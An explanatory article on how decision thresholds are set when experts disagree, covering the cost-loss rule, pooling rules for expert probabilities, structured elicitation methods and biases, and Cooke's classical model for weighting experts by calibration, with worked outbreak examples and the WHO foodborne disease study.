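# Setting decision thresholds when experts disagree

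## Why expert disagreement makes thresholds hard to set

A decision threshold is the value of an estimated quantity at which a decision-maker changes course. A regulator restricts a chemical once the estimated cancer risk passes a set level. A health service turns down a drug that costs too much for the health it brings, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) adds safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability. Some thresholds are based on long records, but many are not, because the danger is rare or new or the science is unfinished. The decision-maker then has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure in which analysts obtain experts' beliefs about an unknown quantity, usually as probabilities or ranges. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the few options when policy decisions must be made before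 there is conclusive evidence.

Experts' estimates often differ, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. A decision-maker who wants one estimate to compare with the threshold then has several, and some may be above the threshold while others are below it.

### The cost-loss rule

The simplest threshold comes from weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents. Suppose the precaution costs C and wholly averts a loss L, where L is larger than C. Whoever takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Whoever does without it pays L if the harmful event comes and nothing if it does not, so if the event has probability p, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is the cheaper course on average when C < p × L, which is to say when

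p > C/L.

Weather forecasters have for decades used the rule that protection is worthwhile when the chance of a loss is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) traces the rule to studies that Murphy published in 1966 and 1977. It takes 1/10 as a typical ratio for people who act on weather warnings, so they protect against a frost when its chance is above 10 per cent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the same rule to a system that can send a doubtful answer to a human reviewer. If the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, review is worthwhile when it costs 20 per cent of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40 per cent.

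The threshold C/L depends only on the cost of the precaution and the severity of the harm, and the experts' estimate of p is compared with it. When the harm is enormous and the precaution costs little, the threshold is very small, and the experts have to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance.

The derivation also assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss and that the aim is to minimise the average loss rather than to avoid ruin. Real cases often break these assumptions. If a precaution averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2C/L. The aim matters too. In Stephenson's example of a month of daily forecasts of a rare hazard, the warning policy with the lowest expected loss raises a false alarm on 8 per cent of the harmless days, while the policy that best limits an extreme monthly total loss does so on 23 per cent. An agency mainly concerned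 about a catastrophic year has reason to act at probabilities somewhat below C/L.

### Deep uncertainty

Stephenson's hazard has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring on any day. Nobody knows whether it will occur tomorrow, but forecasters with good records can estimate such a rate and agree on how to do it, and more years of records would reduce the remaining error. The cost-loss rule works well for this kind of ordinary statistical uncertainty.

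Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. One example is the yearly chance that an unfamiliar virus will cause an epidemic. There is no long record of comparable years to count from, so each estimate depends on a theory of how such viruses spread. New data may not bring the estimates together, because the experts interpret the data through those theories.

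Experts who disagree can still give probabilities, and usually will if asked. But the decision-maker has no basis that all parties accept for preferring one expert's number to another's.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broad sense of disagreement, in which two people disagree whenever they have different levels of confidence in a claim. Two experts disagree in this sense if one puts the probability of a danger at 1 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, even though both think it unlikely.

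One tradition treats disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with the experts. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) cites Einhorn, who in 1974 treated consensus as a necessary feature of expertise, and Hammond, who wrote about bias from ideology or private interest. It contrasts them with Shanteau, and with Mumpower and Stewart, who hold that competent, honest experts will differ over complex problems because they have different views of the causes, the proper methods and the meaning of the data. An agency should find better experts if incompetence explains the disagreement, but better experts will also disagree if the problem itself explains it.

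One reason experts disagree is that they rely on different evidence. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan describes bringing a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature to his interviews. When an expert's answer conflicts with a research group's results, the colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and revises the answer. More often the expert knows it well and discounts it, perhaps because they doubt how the group calibrates its instrument. Two experts can therefore read the same papers and still reason from different evidence, so giving them a reading list helps only when they have forgotten a paper.

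Experts also use different models of the same facts. Morgan cites work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which experts judged the likelihood of each of several explanations of what the chemical does in the body. Two toxicologists may accept every measurement at high doses but estimate very different risks at low doses, because the explanations predict different risks where there are no measurements. Morgan warns that when experts hold very different models, a combined distribution may not adequately represent anybody's judgement.

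Some disagreement comes from the wording of the question. Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they would call likely varied across four orders of magnitude, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Asking for numbers removes that problem, but other terms can still be ambiguous. For example, "an outbreak" might mean ten linked cases or ten thousand. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts warned that misread questions could have influenced the results. They also disagreed about what counts as a policy action, and they wanted an "I don't know" option, which they considered quite distinct from very low confidence.

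The remaining source of disagreement is values. Iskra Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that what passes for expert opinion often contains elements from outside the expert's field, including values. The flame-retardant panel shows how easily this happens, since it also heard an ethical case for restricting the chemicals rather than using them until there was enough proof of harm. That argument is serious, but it concerns how much harm matters and who should bear the burden of proof. In the cost-loss rule, those considerations belong in C and L, not p. If an expert raises p slightly out of caution, an agency that has already set a high L will count the caution twice.

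A bare list of probabilities does not show why experts disagree or how confident each one is. Dieckmann and colleagues mention a study of foodborne illness that separated cases where experts disagree but are each confident from cases where they disagree and are each unsure as well, and the second situation is worse for a decision-maker.

### Five experts and one decision

A health agency must decide whether to pay for a year of precautions against an outbreak. The precautions cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 200 units, so the threshold for paying is a yearly outbreak chance of 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. The agency asks five experts to estimate that chance.

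| Expert's estimate of the yearly chance | Expected loss without precautions | Decision on this estimate alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.02 | do not act |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.2 | do not act |
| 0.3 per cent | 0.6 | do not act |
| 1 per cent | 2 | act |
| 5 per cent | 10 | act |

The agency would like one probability, so it turns to pooling, which means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a mathematical rule. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number: 6.41/5, or 1.28 per cent. The median is the middle estimate, 0.3 per cent. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together, which comes to about 0.27 per cent. (Strictly, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains, geometric averages need rescaling so that the chances of an outbreak and of no outbreak add up to one. Here that makes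 almost no difference: 0.272 per cent becomes 0.275.)

The arithmetic mean of the experts' answers is well above 0.5 per cent, so an agency that uses it pays for the precautions, while an agency that uses the median or the geometric mean does not. The experts, their answers and the costs are the same in each case, so the decision depends entirely on the rule for combining the answers. A commitment to treat all the experts equally would not tell the agency which rule to use, because all three rules already treat them equally.

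The rules give different results because they are sensitive to different experts' estimates. The estimate of 5 per cent makes up 78 per cent of the sum behind the arithmetic mean. Without it, the mean of the other four is 0.35 per cent and the agency would not act. The lowest estimate could fall to zero and barely change the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean depends on ratios, which is why *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents it as the rule that gives low probabilities proper weight. It would have reached the threshold if the lowest estimate had been 0.21 per cent instead of 0.01, and it would have been zero if that estimate had been zero, whatever the other experts said.

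The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) offers it as a pooling method that is less sensitive to outliers. This is useful if the expert at 5 per cent misread the question, but harmful if that expert is the only one who has seen the latest field reports. The choice of panel matters as much here as the choice of rule. If the most optimistic expert had declined to take part, the median of the other four estimates would be 0.65 per cent and the geometric mean 0.62 per cent, and all three rules would favour the precautions.

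For many decisions, the choice of rule makes no difference. With the cost still at 1, under all three rules the precautions are not worth taking if the loss is below 78 units and are worth taking if it is above 367. Tammet and colleagues prove that with two reports and a threshold of one half, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and a rule that multiplies the experts' odds always lead to the same decision. That guarantee does not hold for rare disasters, where thresholds are far below one half.

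### Which rule fits which disagreement

Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on how the numbers came about. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. They give the case of a question about "Cambridge" that may concern the English city or the one in Massachusetts: if the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true of one and 80 per cent of the other, and the two readings are equally likely, the answer is 55 per cent. Rival scientific models can fit this pattern, provided that one of them is right and the weights are the chances of each being right. The geometric mean is correct for two experts who are repeating the same evidence, and also for two who hold separate evidence but report log-odds twice as large as it justifies. (The odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence, and log-odds are their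 logarithm.)

If the experts hold independent evidence and started from the same prior probability, neither mean is correct, because their evidence should accumulate. If two such experts start from even odds and each say 80 per cent, their combined evidence justifies 94 per cent. If all five outbreak experts started from a chance of 0.1 per cent, their combined evidence implies about 14 per cent, far above the highest individual estimate. If they started from 0.5 per cent, it implies about 0.025 per cent. The agency's decision would therefore depend on a prior that nobody asked the experts to state.

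Combining expert reports with a rule that doesn't fit the situation leads to worse results. In simulated betting, Tammet and colleagues found that a gambler who averaged two independent reports gave up about a fifth of the attainable logarithmic growth in wealth, while one who multiplied the odds when averaging was correct lost money. The simulations specified where every report came from, but reports from a real panel reflect a mix of shared evidence, private evidence, rival models and misread questions, in proportions that the agency can only guess.

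Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, writing about climate policy, drew a blunt lesson: difficulty in combining experts is a warning to look for another kind of analysis, and a better formula is the wrong thing to seek. Others think that a better formula, or a better conversation among the experts, can do a good deal. The main answers are these:

- Weight the experts by tested accuracy, as Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, recommend, by asking them questions whose answers are on record and giving more influence to those who score well.
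- Have the experts confer, so that they can share evidence and clear up misreadings before each gives a final estimate.
- Report each expert separately, which Morgan generally prefers, and let the decision-maker see the whole range.
- Choose a rule that needs no agreed probability, for instance by looking for a precaution that performs acceptably whichever of the five experts is right.

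## How experts' uncertainty is elicited

All these approaches start from the experts' individual answers, so an analyst's mistakes in collecting them affect the decision. The agency in the outbreak example asked each expert for a single figure. Analysts ask for a probability distribution instead when they also want to know how sure each expert is. The distribution shows how likely the expert thinks each possible value is.

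Structured expert judgement is expert elicitation that follows a written, documented protocol for questioning experts and handling their answers. Knol, Slottje and colleagues describe one such protocol in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010). They divide the work into seven steps:

1. Characterise the uncertainty and decide whether experts can help with it.
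2. Settle the scope and format, such as the number of experts and whether to interview them singly or together.
3. Select the experts.
4. Write the questions and decide what form the answers will take.
5. Prepare the session and brief the experts.
6. Train the experts, question them and let them check their answers.
7. Combine the answers if necessary, and report them.

Analysts often have to go back a step, for instance when a trial run shows that a question is unclear.

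### Choosing the experts

Elicitation can only summarise knowledge that already exists in some form. Knol and colleagues warn that training and discussion will not make up for knowledge that nobody has. Soares, Colson and colleagues give the example of infection rates for a new virus in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (2024), a task force report from the health-economics society ISPOR.

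Knol and colleagues cite practitioners who want at least six experts and see little benefit in more than 12. The budget often determines whether experts meet as a group or are interviewed individually. The organisers of an elicitation on ultrafine air particles brought 12 European experts together for two days for about 20,000 euros, not counting the organisers' own preparation and analysis. A Dutch team studying *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that spreads when chickens are processed, interviewed 12 experts individually for roughly 50,000 euros, including analysis. A doctoral student studying genetically modified crops had no money for travel, so he also interviewed experts individually, and his team later suspected that the experts had understood the questions differently from one another.

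The ultrafine-particle organisers searched the literature for people with at least two papers on the subject, asked them to nominate experts, and invited those with the most nominations, at most one per organisation. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) are wary of nominations because people may recommend others who think as they do. They suggest choosing experts by research output or known experience instead, and recording every expert's conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with a conflict is rarely practical, since the doctors who know a treatment best are often the most invested in it.

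The experts also have to agree to take part. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, invited 27 urologists and oncologists. Ten agreed, seven gave an interview and six completed the task. The median wait from invitation to interview was 98 days, and the interviews lasted 28 minutes on average. As the outbreak example showed, one absent expert can reverse the result, so a reader needs to know who declined as well as who took part.

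### Writing a question with a definite answer

Suppose an agency is considering a limit on a dry-cleaning solvent and asks, "How dangerous is this exposure?" One toxicologist may think of headaches among workers and another of cancer among the neighbours. A usable question fixes the quantity, the population, the period and the conditions:

*Consider 10,000 adults who start work in dry-cleaning shops at 25 and for 20 years breathe air with an average of 10 parts per million of the solvent during working hours. Assume that the solvent can cause bladder cancer in people. How many more of them will develop bladder cancer by the age of 75 than if the air had contained none?*

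The assumption that the solvent causes cancer separates doubt about whether it does from uncertainty about the number of cases. Without it, some experts would include their doubt about the cause in their estimates of the number of cases, and others would not. The analyst can ask separately how likely the solvent is to cause cancer, then multiply the two probabilities. If an expert gives a 60 per cent chance that the solvent causes bladder cancer, and a 25 per cent chance of more than 20 extra cases if it does, the chance of more than 20 extra cases from the solvent is 15 per cent. The ultrafine-particle organisers also told their experts to assume a causal link when judging the possible mechanisms.

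The question is about a number of people because an expert could in principle observe that number. Bojke and colleagues recommend asking for proportions and frequencies, and advise against asking directly for odds ratios or regression coefficients. The *Campylobacter* team needed coefficients for a model, but their experts did not know enough to judge them. The team therefore asked about more familiar quantities and worked backwards to the coefficients that would produce those answers.

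Experts can also confuse uncertainty with variation between people. An expert who is fairly sure of the total number affected may still give a wide range to reflect that some workers are far more susceptible than others. Asking about 10,000 people at once makes this mistake less likely.

Questions put to experts often leave something unspecified. Grigore and colleagues asked what proportion of a group of prostate-cancer patients would become paraplegic. They specified the disease, the complication and the type of drug, but the question as printed sets no time limit. One of their experts objected to a companion question because it covered several kinds of patient who, the expert thought, needed separate answers. Knol and colleagues report that slight rewording has shifted answers by 4 to 15 per cent. They recommend testing the questions first on people outside the panel, as the *Campylobacter*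 team did with two experts. Changing the wording partway through a series of separate interviews makes the later answers hard to compare with the earlier ones.

### Three ways to draw out a distribution

The analyst can fix the probabilities and ask the expert for the corresponding values, or do the reverse. Here is how one imaginary toxicologist might answer the solvent question under three methods.

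| Method | What the analyst fixes | What the toxicologist answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles | probabilities of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent | 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 extra cases |
| Fixed intervals | ranges of 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–50 and over 50 extra cases | 25, 25, 25, 20 and 5 per cent |
| Histogram | the same ranges, and 20 counters to place in them | 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 counters |

A quantile is the value below which an expert thinks the truth lies with a stated probability. The analyst might first ask for a number so low that there is only 1 chance in 20 of the truth being lower, and then for one so high that there is only 1 chance in 20 of it being higher. The toxicologist says 2 and 50, which are the ends of her 90 per cent interval. The analyst then asks for the median, the number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and she says 10. For the 25 per cent quantile,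 the analyst asks her to suppose that the truth is below 10 and to split that range into two equally likely parts. She splits it at 5. Analysts call this bisection.

With fixed intervals, the expert gives a probability for each range, and the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. The histogram is a visual form of the same task, in which she moves 20 counters between columns until the picture looks right. Each counter is worth 5 per cent, so she can't show a smaller chance than that, which is a problem when the decision depends on a remote possibility.

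These answers show only that the chance of more than 30 extra cases is between 5 and 25 per cent. Analysts fill such gaps by fitting a smooth curve, and the result depends on the curve they choose. If the analyst spreads the expert's 20 per cent evenly between 20 and 50 cases, the chance of exceeding 30 is about 18 per cent. A lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail and fits her five quantiles closely, gives about 14 per cent. An agency whose decision depends on whether there will be more than 30 extra cases would do better to make 30 one of the boundaries, so that the expert judges the chance herself, but boundaries can suggest to her which values the analyst thinks plausible.

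The toxicologist in the table is perfectly consistent, but real experts may not be. It is hard to test which method records their beliefs best, because nobody can see a belief and compare it with the answer. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), the full report of the project behind the reference methods, describes an experiment that avoided this problem by controlling what people knew. In it, 72 students with a health background or clinical training each played a doctor on a computer. On each simulated day, the student gave one of two pills to between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many lost their symptoms. After 10 or 25 days with the better pill, the student stated a distribution for the proportion of all patients it would help. The researchers knew what each student had seen, so they could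 calculate the distribution that the data justified.

Every student used both bisection and counters. The two were equally good at locating the proportion, but neither conveyed uncertainty well. After 25 days of steady results, the students' distributions were typically about four times as wide as the data justified, measured by the standard deviation, and bisection tended to give wider distributions than counters. After 10 days of erratic results, the distributions were only about half as wide as the data justified. This pattern would arise if people gave much the same width whatever the evidence. About 65 per cent of the students said they would choose counters next time, and 32 per cent said bisection.

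The clinicians in the study by Grigore and colleagues answered using two methods. One was a 20-cross histogram. In the other, a hybrid method, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, then a probability for each of four intervals that a computer built from those values. The average of the experts' distributions had a mean of 10 per cent with the histogram and 14 per cent with the hybrid. Using these results, a model of a cancer drug's cost-effectiveness gave a cost per quality-adjusted life year (the equivalent of one year in full health) of about £174,200 with the histogram and £162,600 with the hybrid. Both were above the usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000. With six experts, the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance.

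Most of these clinicians found the histogram easier, but five of the seven would have chosen the hybrid for a future exercise. One thought the hybrid was more accurate because it made them think more carefully. Another gave up on the histogram, saying that 20 crosses were too few. Given these results, it seems reasonable that Bojke and colleagues accept either fixed values or fixed probabilities, and mainly ask decision-makers to use the same method from case to case.

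### Anchoring, availability and overconfidence

Anchoring means starting from an initial number and adjusting too little away from it. A doctor may stay close to the result of a trial they know was poor, and even arbitrary numbers have an effect. Availability means judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, such as one memorable treatment failure. Both can lead to overconfidence, where the ranges people give are too narrow. Bojke and colleagues give the example of 80 per cent intervals that contain the truth less than half the time, and note that both experts and novices are prone to this.

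One review of the remedies for overconfidence favours asking for each part of a range separately. Soll and Klayman found that students who gave a lowest, a highest and a median value separately were less overconfident than students who gave an 80 per cent interval in one go. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues added a question, asking epidemiologists and ecologists how likely it was that their range contained the truth. The experts could then revise the range, and they widened it further.

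How far to trust this advice is less clear. Bojke and colleagues call the evidence strong in their full report, but in their shorter article on reference methods they use the same advice as an example of conclusions that are generally anecdotal. None of the evidence concerned health decisions, and several of the experiments used students. In their own experiment, they asked students for bounds first, and those with little evidence were still overconfident. Students with plenty of evidence were underconfident, so a procedure that widens ranges would have made their answers worse.

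There is weaker support for asking for the bounds before the central estimate. All five protocols that Soares and colleagues compare use this order, to stop experts from anchoring on the central estimate, but some experiments suggest that a median people produce themselves biases them less than a number from someone else. If so, keeping stray numbers out of the materials, including example values on a form, matters more than question order. Experts also need the key papers, but Knol and colleagues caution that a literature summary in the briefing document may lead experts to rely mainly on what it contains.

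Repeated feedback on accuracy reduces overconfidence. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, and they tend to be well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. But the skill does not carry over to other subjects, and an expert on rare disasters gets almost no such feedback. Analysts can instead offer practice questions with known answers, if they can find some close enough to every expert's field.

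Showing experts a graph of their own answers has a different purpose, to catch errors in recording them. All six of Grigore's experts accepted the curves fitted to their answers without changes, which is mildly reassuring, though accepting a curve takes less effort than correcting it. Asking for the same judgement in two ways is a stricter check. The genetically modified crops team had experts rate the importance of each uncertainty from 0 to 1, then divide poker chips among the uncertainties according to what they would pay to remove them. The two sets of priorities did not match well, and the team could not find out why.

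Simply warning experts that people's ranges are too narrow has little effect. Training that explains the causes and teaches a way to counter them works better, though not for every bias. A course for petroleum engineering students reduced their overconfidence but not their anchoring, possibly because they did not know the field well enough to replace the anchor with a better value.

### What a report must contain

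There is no standard method that a reader can assume the analysts followed. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 guidelines and found that they all agreed on only a few points, such as piloting the questions and recording the experts' reasons. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, likewise found only limited research to support the choice of methods. Bojke and colleagues therefore want analysts to document and justify every choice, in an appendix if the main report has no room. Together with the task force's list of the elements of an elicitation, this means that a reader should be able to find:

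- how the analysts found the experts, what the experts' relevant knowledge is and what interests they declared;
- the wording of each question, the background material and the training;
- the method for recording distributions, and whether the experts answered alone or after discussion;
- each expert's distribution and reasons, under a number instead of a name if necessary, and any revisions;
- the curves fitted to the answers, the rule for combining them, and how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

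The experts' reasons are easy to leave out, but a reader needs them to judge an extreme answer.

Published work often falls well short of this. Soares and colleagues cite a review by Cadham and colleagues of health modelling studies up to June 2021, which found 40 studies that used structured methods and 112 whose methods were informal or impossible to determine. They also cite van Hest and colleagues, who examined 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Experts had supplied information for 23 of the submissions, covering 173 model inputs, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire. Much of this input came from advisory boards and ad hoc consultation, so it would be unfair to count all of it as failed structured elicitation.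 For the same reason, readers learn little about the method from the phrase "based on expert opinion". *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review of 23 studies, identified six different ways of consulting experts, from an informal conversation with one person to a full protocol. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* found details missing from recent cancer submissions to NICE as well, even though several guides to good practice were available by then.

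## Weighting experts by their tested accuracy

A good protocol helps experts to say what they believe, but it does not show whose beliefs deserve the most trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts on questions with known answers. An expert might give 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles for many quantities. If her probabilities are right, about 5 per cent of the true values will lie below her 5 per cent quantiles, 45 per cent between those and her medians, and so on. Her probabilities can therefore be tested as a statistical hypothesis. Cooke published his method in 1991 and called it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing.

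The main reason to test experts is that many are poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, found that 73 per cent of 322 experts from studies before 2006 scored below 0.05 for calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 33 later applications, Colson and Cooke judged fewer than a third of the experts statistically accurate. An agency that weights all experts equally will usually give most of the weight to people whose stated probabilities are inaccurate.

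Analysts can test experts on related questions even when the answer an agency needs is unknown. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that a problem suits expert judgement only if a relevant science exists, and that such a science will contain measurements of related things. For example, nobody will poison people to measure how toxic a substance is to them, but there may be measurements for other species that analysts can ask about.

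### Choosing the test questions

The best test questions are predictions in the experts' own field that can soon be checked. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. The analysts could test its members on the figures for 2015 to 2018, if the only source for them is a report due in December. More often, analysts have to use past data that the experts are unlikely to have seen, or data from a related subject. For example, when a parasite was newly found in one species of oyster, analysts asked experts about other combinations of parasite and oyster.

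The experts should not know the answers to the test questions, but they should know enough to give a sensible range. In an early study of space debris, analysts asked experts how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Their scores were therefore probably a poor measure of how well they could judge the next ten years.

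### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth falls into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N test questions, the analyst works out the share of true values that fell into each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures how far s is from p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

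An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. I is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable exceeds the expert's value, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

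Suppose an expert answers ten test questions and the true values fall into the bins in shares of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The outer bins contribute 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 and the inner bins 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094, so I is 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, which a chi-square variable exceeds 83 per cent of the time, so the expert scores 0.83. No expert can score higher on ten questions, because each bin holds a whole number of true values and the shares therefore cannot exactly match the expected 0.05 and 0.45.

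An overconfident expert might have shares of (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). The outer bins contribute 0.6 × ln 6 = 1.075 and the inner bins contribute 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.324. This gives I = 0.751 and 2N × I = 15.0, for a score of about 0.002. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| True values in each bin, lowest to highest | 2N × I | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
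| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.86 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The expert with nine true values in the third bin gave 90 per cent intervals that contained nine of the ten true values, exactly the intended share. But all ten values were above the expert's medians, so the expert consistently guessed too low, and the score is nearly as bad as for gross overconfidence. An expert whose ranges caught all ten values still scores 0.55, because with only ten questions it is hard to tell ranges that are too wide from ranges that are right.

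Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right, yet that expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower bin. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good. But the next step of the method makes an expert's weight proportional to the score, so one expert may get twice the influence of another even when the test cannot really tell them apart.

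More test questions would help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a typical one-day workshop. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) accepts that ten questions can identify only large differences in performance. He defends the number as a compromise that saves the experts' time, arguing that most panels contain such large differences.

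### The information score and the final weight

An expert could be well calibrated and useless, by giving ranges so wide that they exclude almost nothing. The second score measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over a background range. To set that range for a question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values that any expert gave, includes the true value if it is known, and extends the interval by 10 per cent at each end. (When the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale.) If the expert's four bins cover shares r₁ to r₄ of the background range, the information score for the question is

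0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

and the expert's overall score is the average across questions. For a percentage, where the analyst can simply use 0 to 100 as the background, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. Width is not quite what the formula measures. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because that expert has put 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

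The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off:

weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration is at or above the cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them to average the experts' distributions. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore cannot make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

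Cooke shows that the cut-off encourages honesty, because with it experts can expect the greatest weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine where the cut-off should be. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01. Others try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight.

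Such a result can be fragile. In one of those studies, five property specialists forecast office rents in Dutch cities, and one portfolio manager got all the weight. When Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 test questions one at a time, eight of the removals changed the combined forecast by about as much as the specialists differed among themselves. *Cooke’s Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, repeated this kind of check on 49 studies and found that larger panels seem to give steadier results.

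### What the weights do to the outbreak decision

The agency in the outbreak example had five estimates of the yearly chance of an outbreak and a threshold of 0.5 per cent. To use the classical model, it would have to ask the experts about a quantity that has quantiles, such as the number of outbreaks in 100,000 comparable years. Suppose it does this, and each estimate is the mean of that expert's distribution. Suppose also that the cut-off is 0.05 and the experts answer ten test questions, with the invented results below.

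| Expert's estimate | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 36 per cent |
| 0.3 per cent | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 29 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 26 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.002 | 2.5 | below the cut-off | 0 |

The weighted mean is 0.38 per cent, so the agency does not pay for the precautions. With equal weighting, the mean was 1.28 per cent and the agency did pay. If the experts at 0.1 and 5 per cent had swapped test results, the weighted mean would be 2.2 per cent, and the case for paying would be stronger than with equal weighting.

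The decision depends almost entirely on the expert who estimated 5 per cent, because a weight of only about 2.5 per cent on that estimate would raise the mean above the threshold. This expert missed six of the ten true values. With four misses, two on each side, the calibration score would have been 0.10, the weight 10 per cent and the mean 0.84 per cent, so different results on two test questions would have reversed the decision. When a threshold is low and one estimate is far above the rest, the agency should check how the result changes as it removes test questions, just as it would check the effect of changing the pooling rule.

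### Where foodborne disease comes from

The World Health Organization (WHO) ran one of the largest applications of the method. In 2007 it set up a group to estimate how much illness food causes worldwide. Most of the germs involved also spread through water, animals or other people, and for most countries nobody had data on the share of illness each route causes. In 2013 and 2014 the group therefore asked experts to estimate these shares for 18 infectious agents and lead in 14 subregions.

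*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers recruited experts by asking professional networks for names and emailing 299 people. Of these, 154 were interested, 100 enrolled and 72 gave usable answers. Lack of time was the main reason for dropping out. The organisers did not require a publication record, since that would have excluded field workers in developing countries. They formed panels of 6 to 15 people for each hazard, and many experts served on several.

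Interviewers telephoned each expert with 10 to 12 test questions, to be answered without looking anything up. For one question, the experts had to predict how many laboratory-confirmed *Campylobacter* infections per 100,000 people the European Food Safety Authority would report for 2012. For another, they had to say what an earlier review had found about the effect of water and hygiene measures on diarrhoea. They then had four weeks to complete spreadsheets with the real questions, and could consult any source. For each disease and subregion, they gave 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles for the percentage of cases that people catch through food, animals, human contact, water, soil and other routes. The test therefore measured how well the experts judged from memory, which may differ from how well they judge when they have four weeks and can consult sources.

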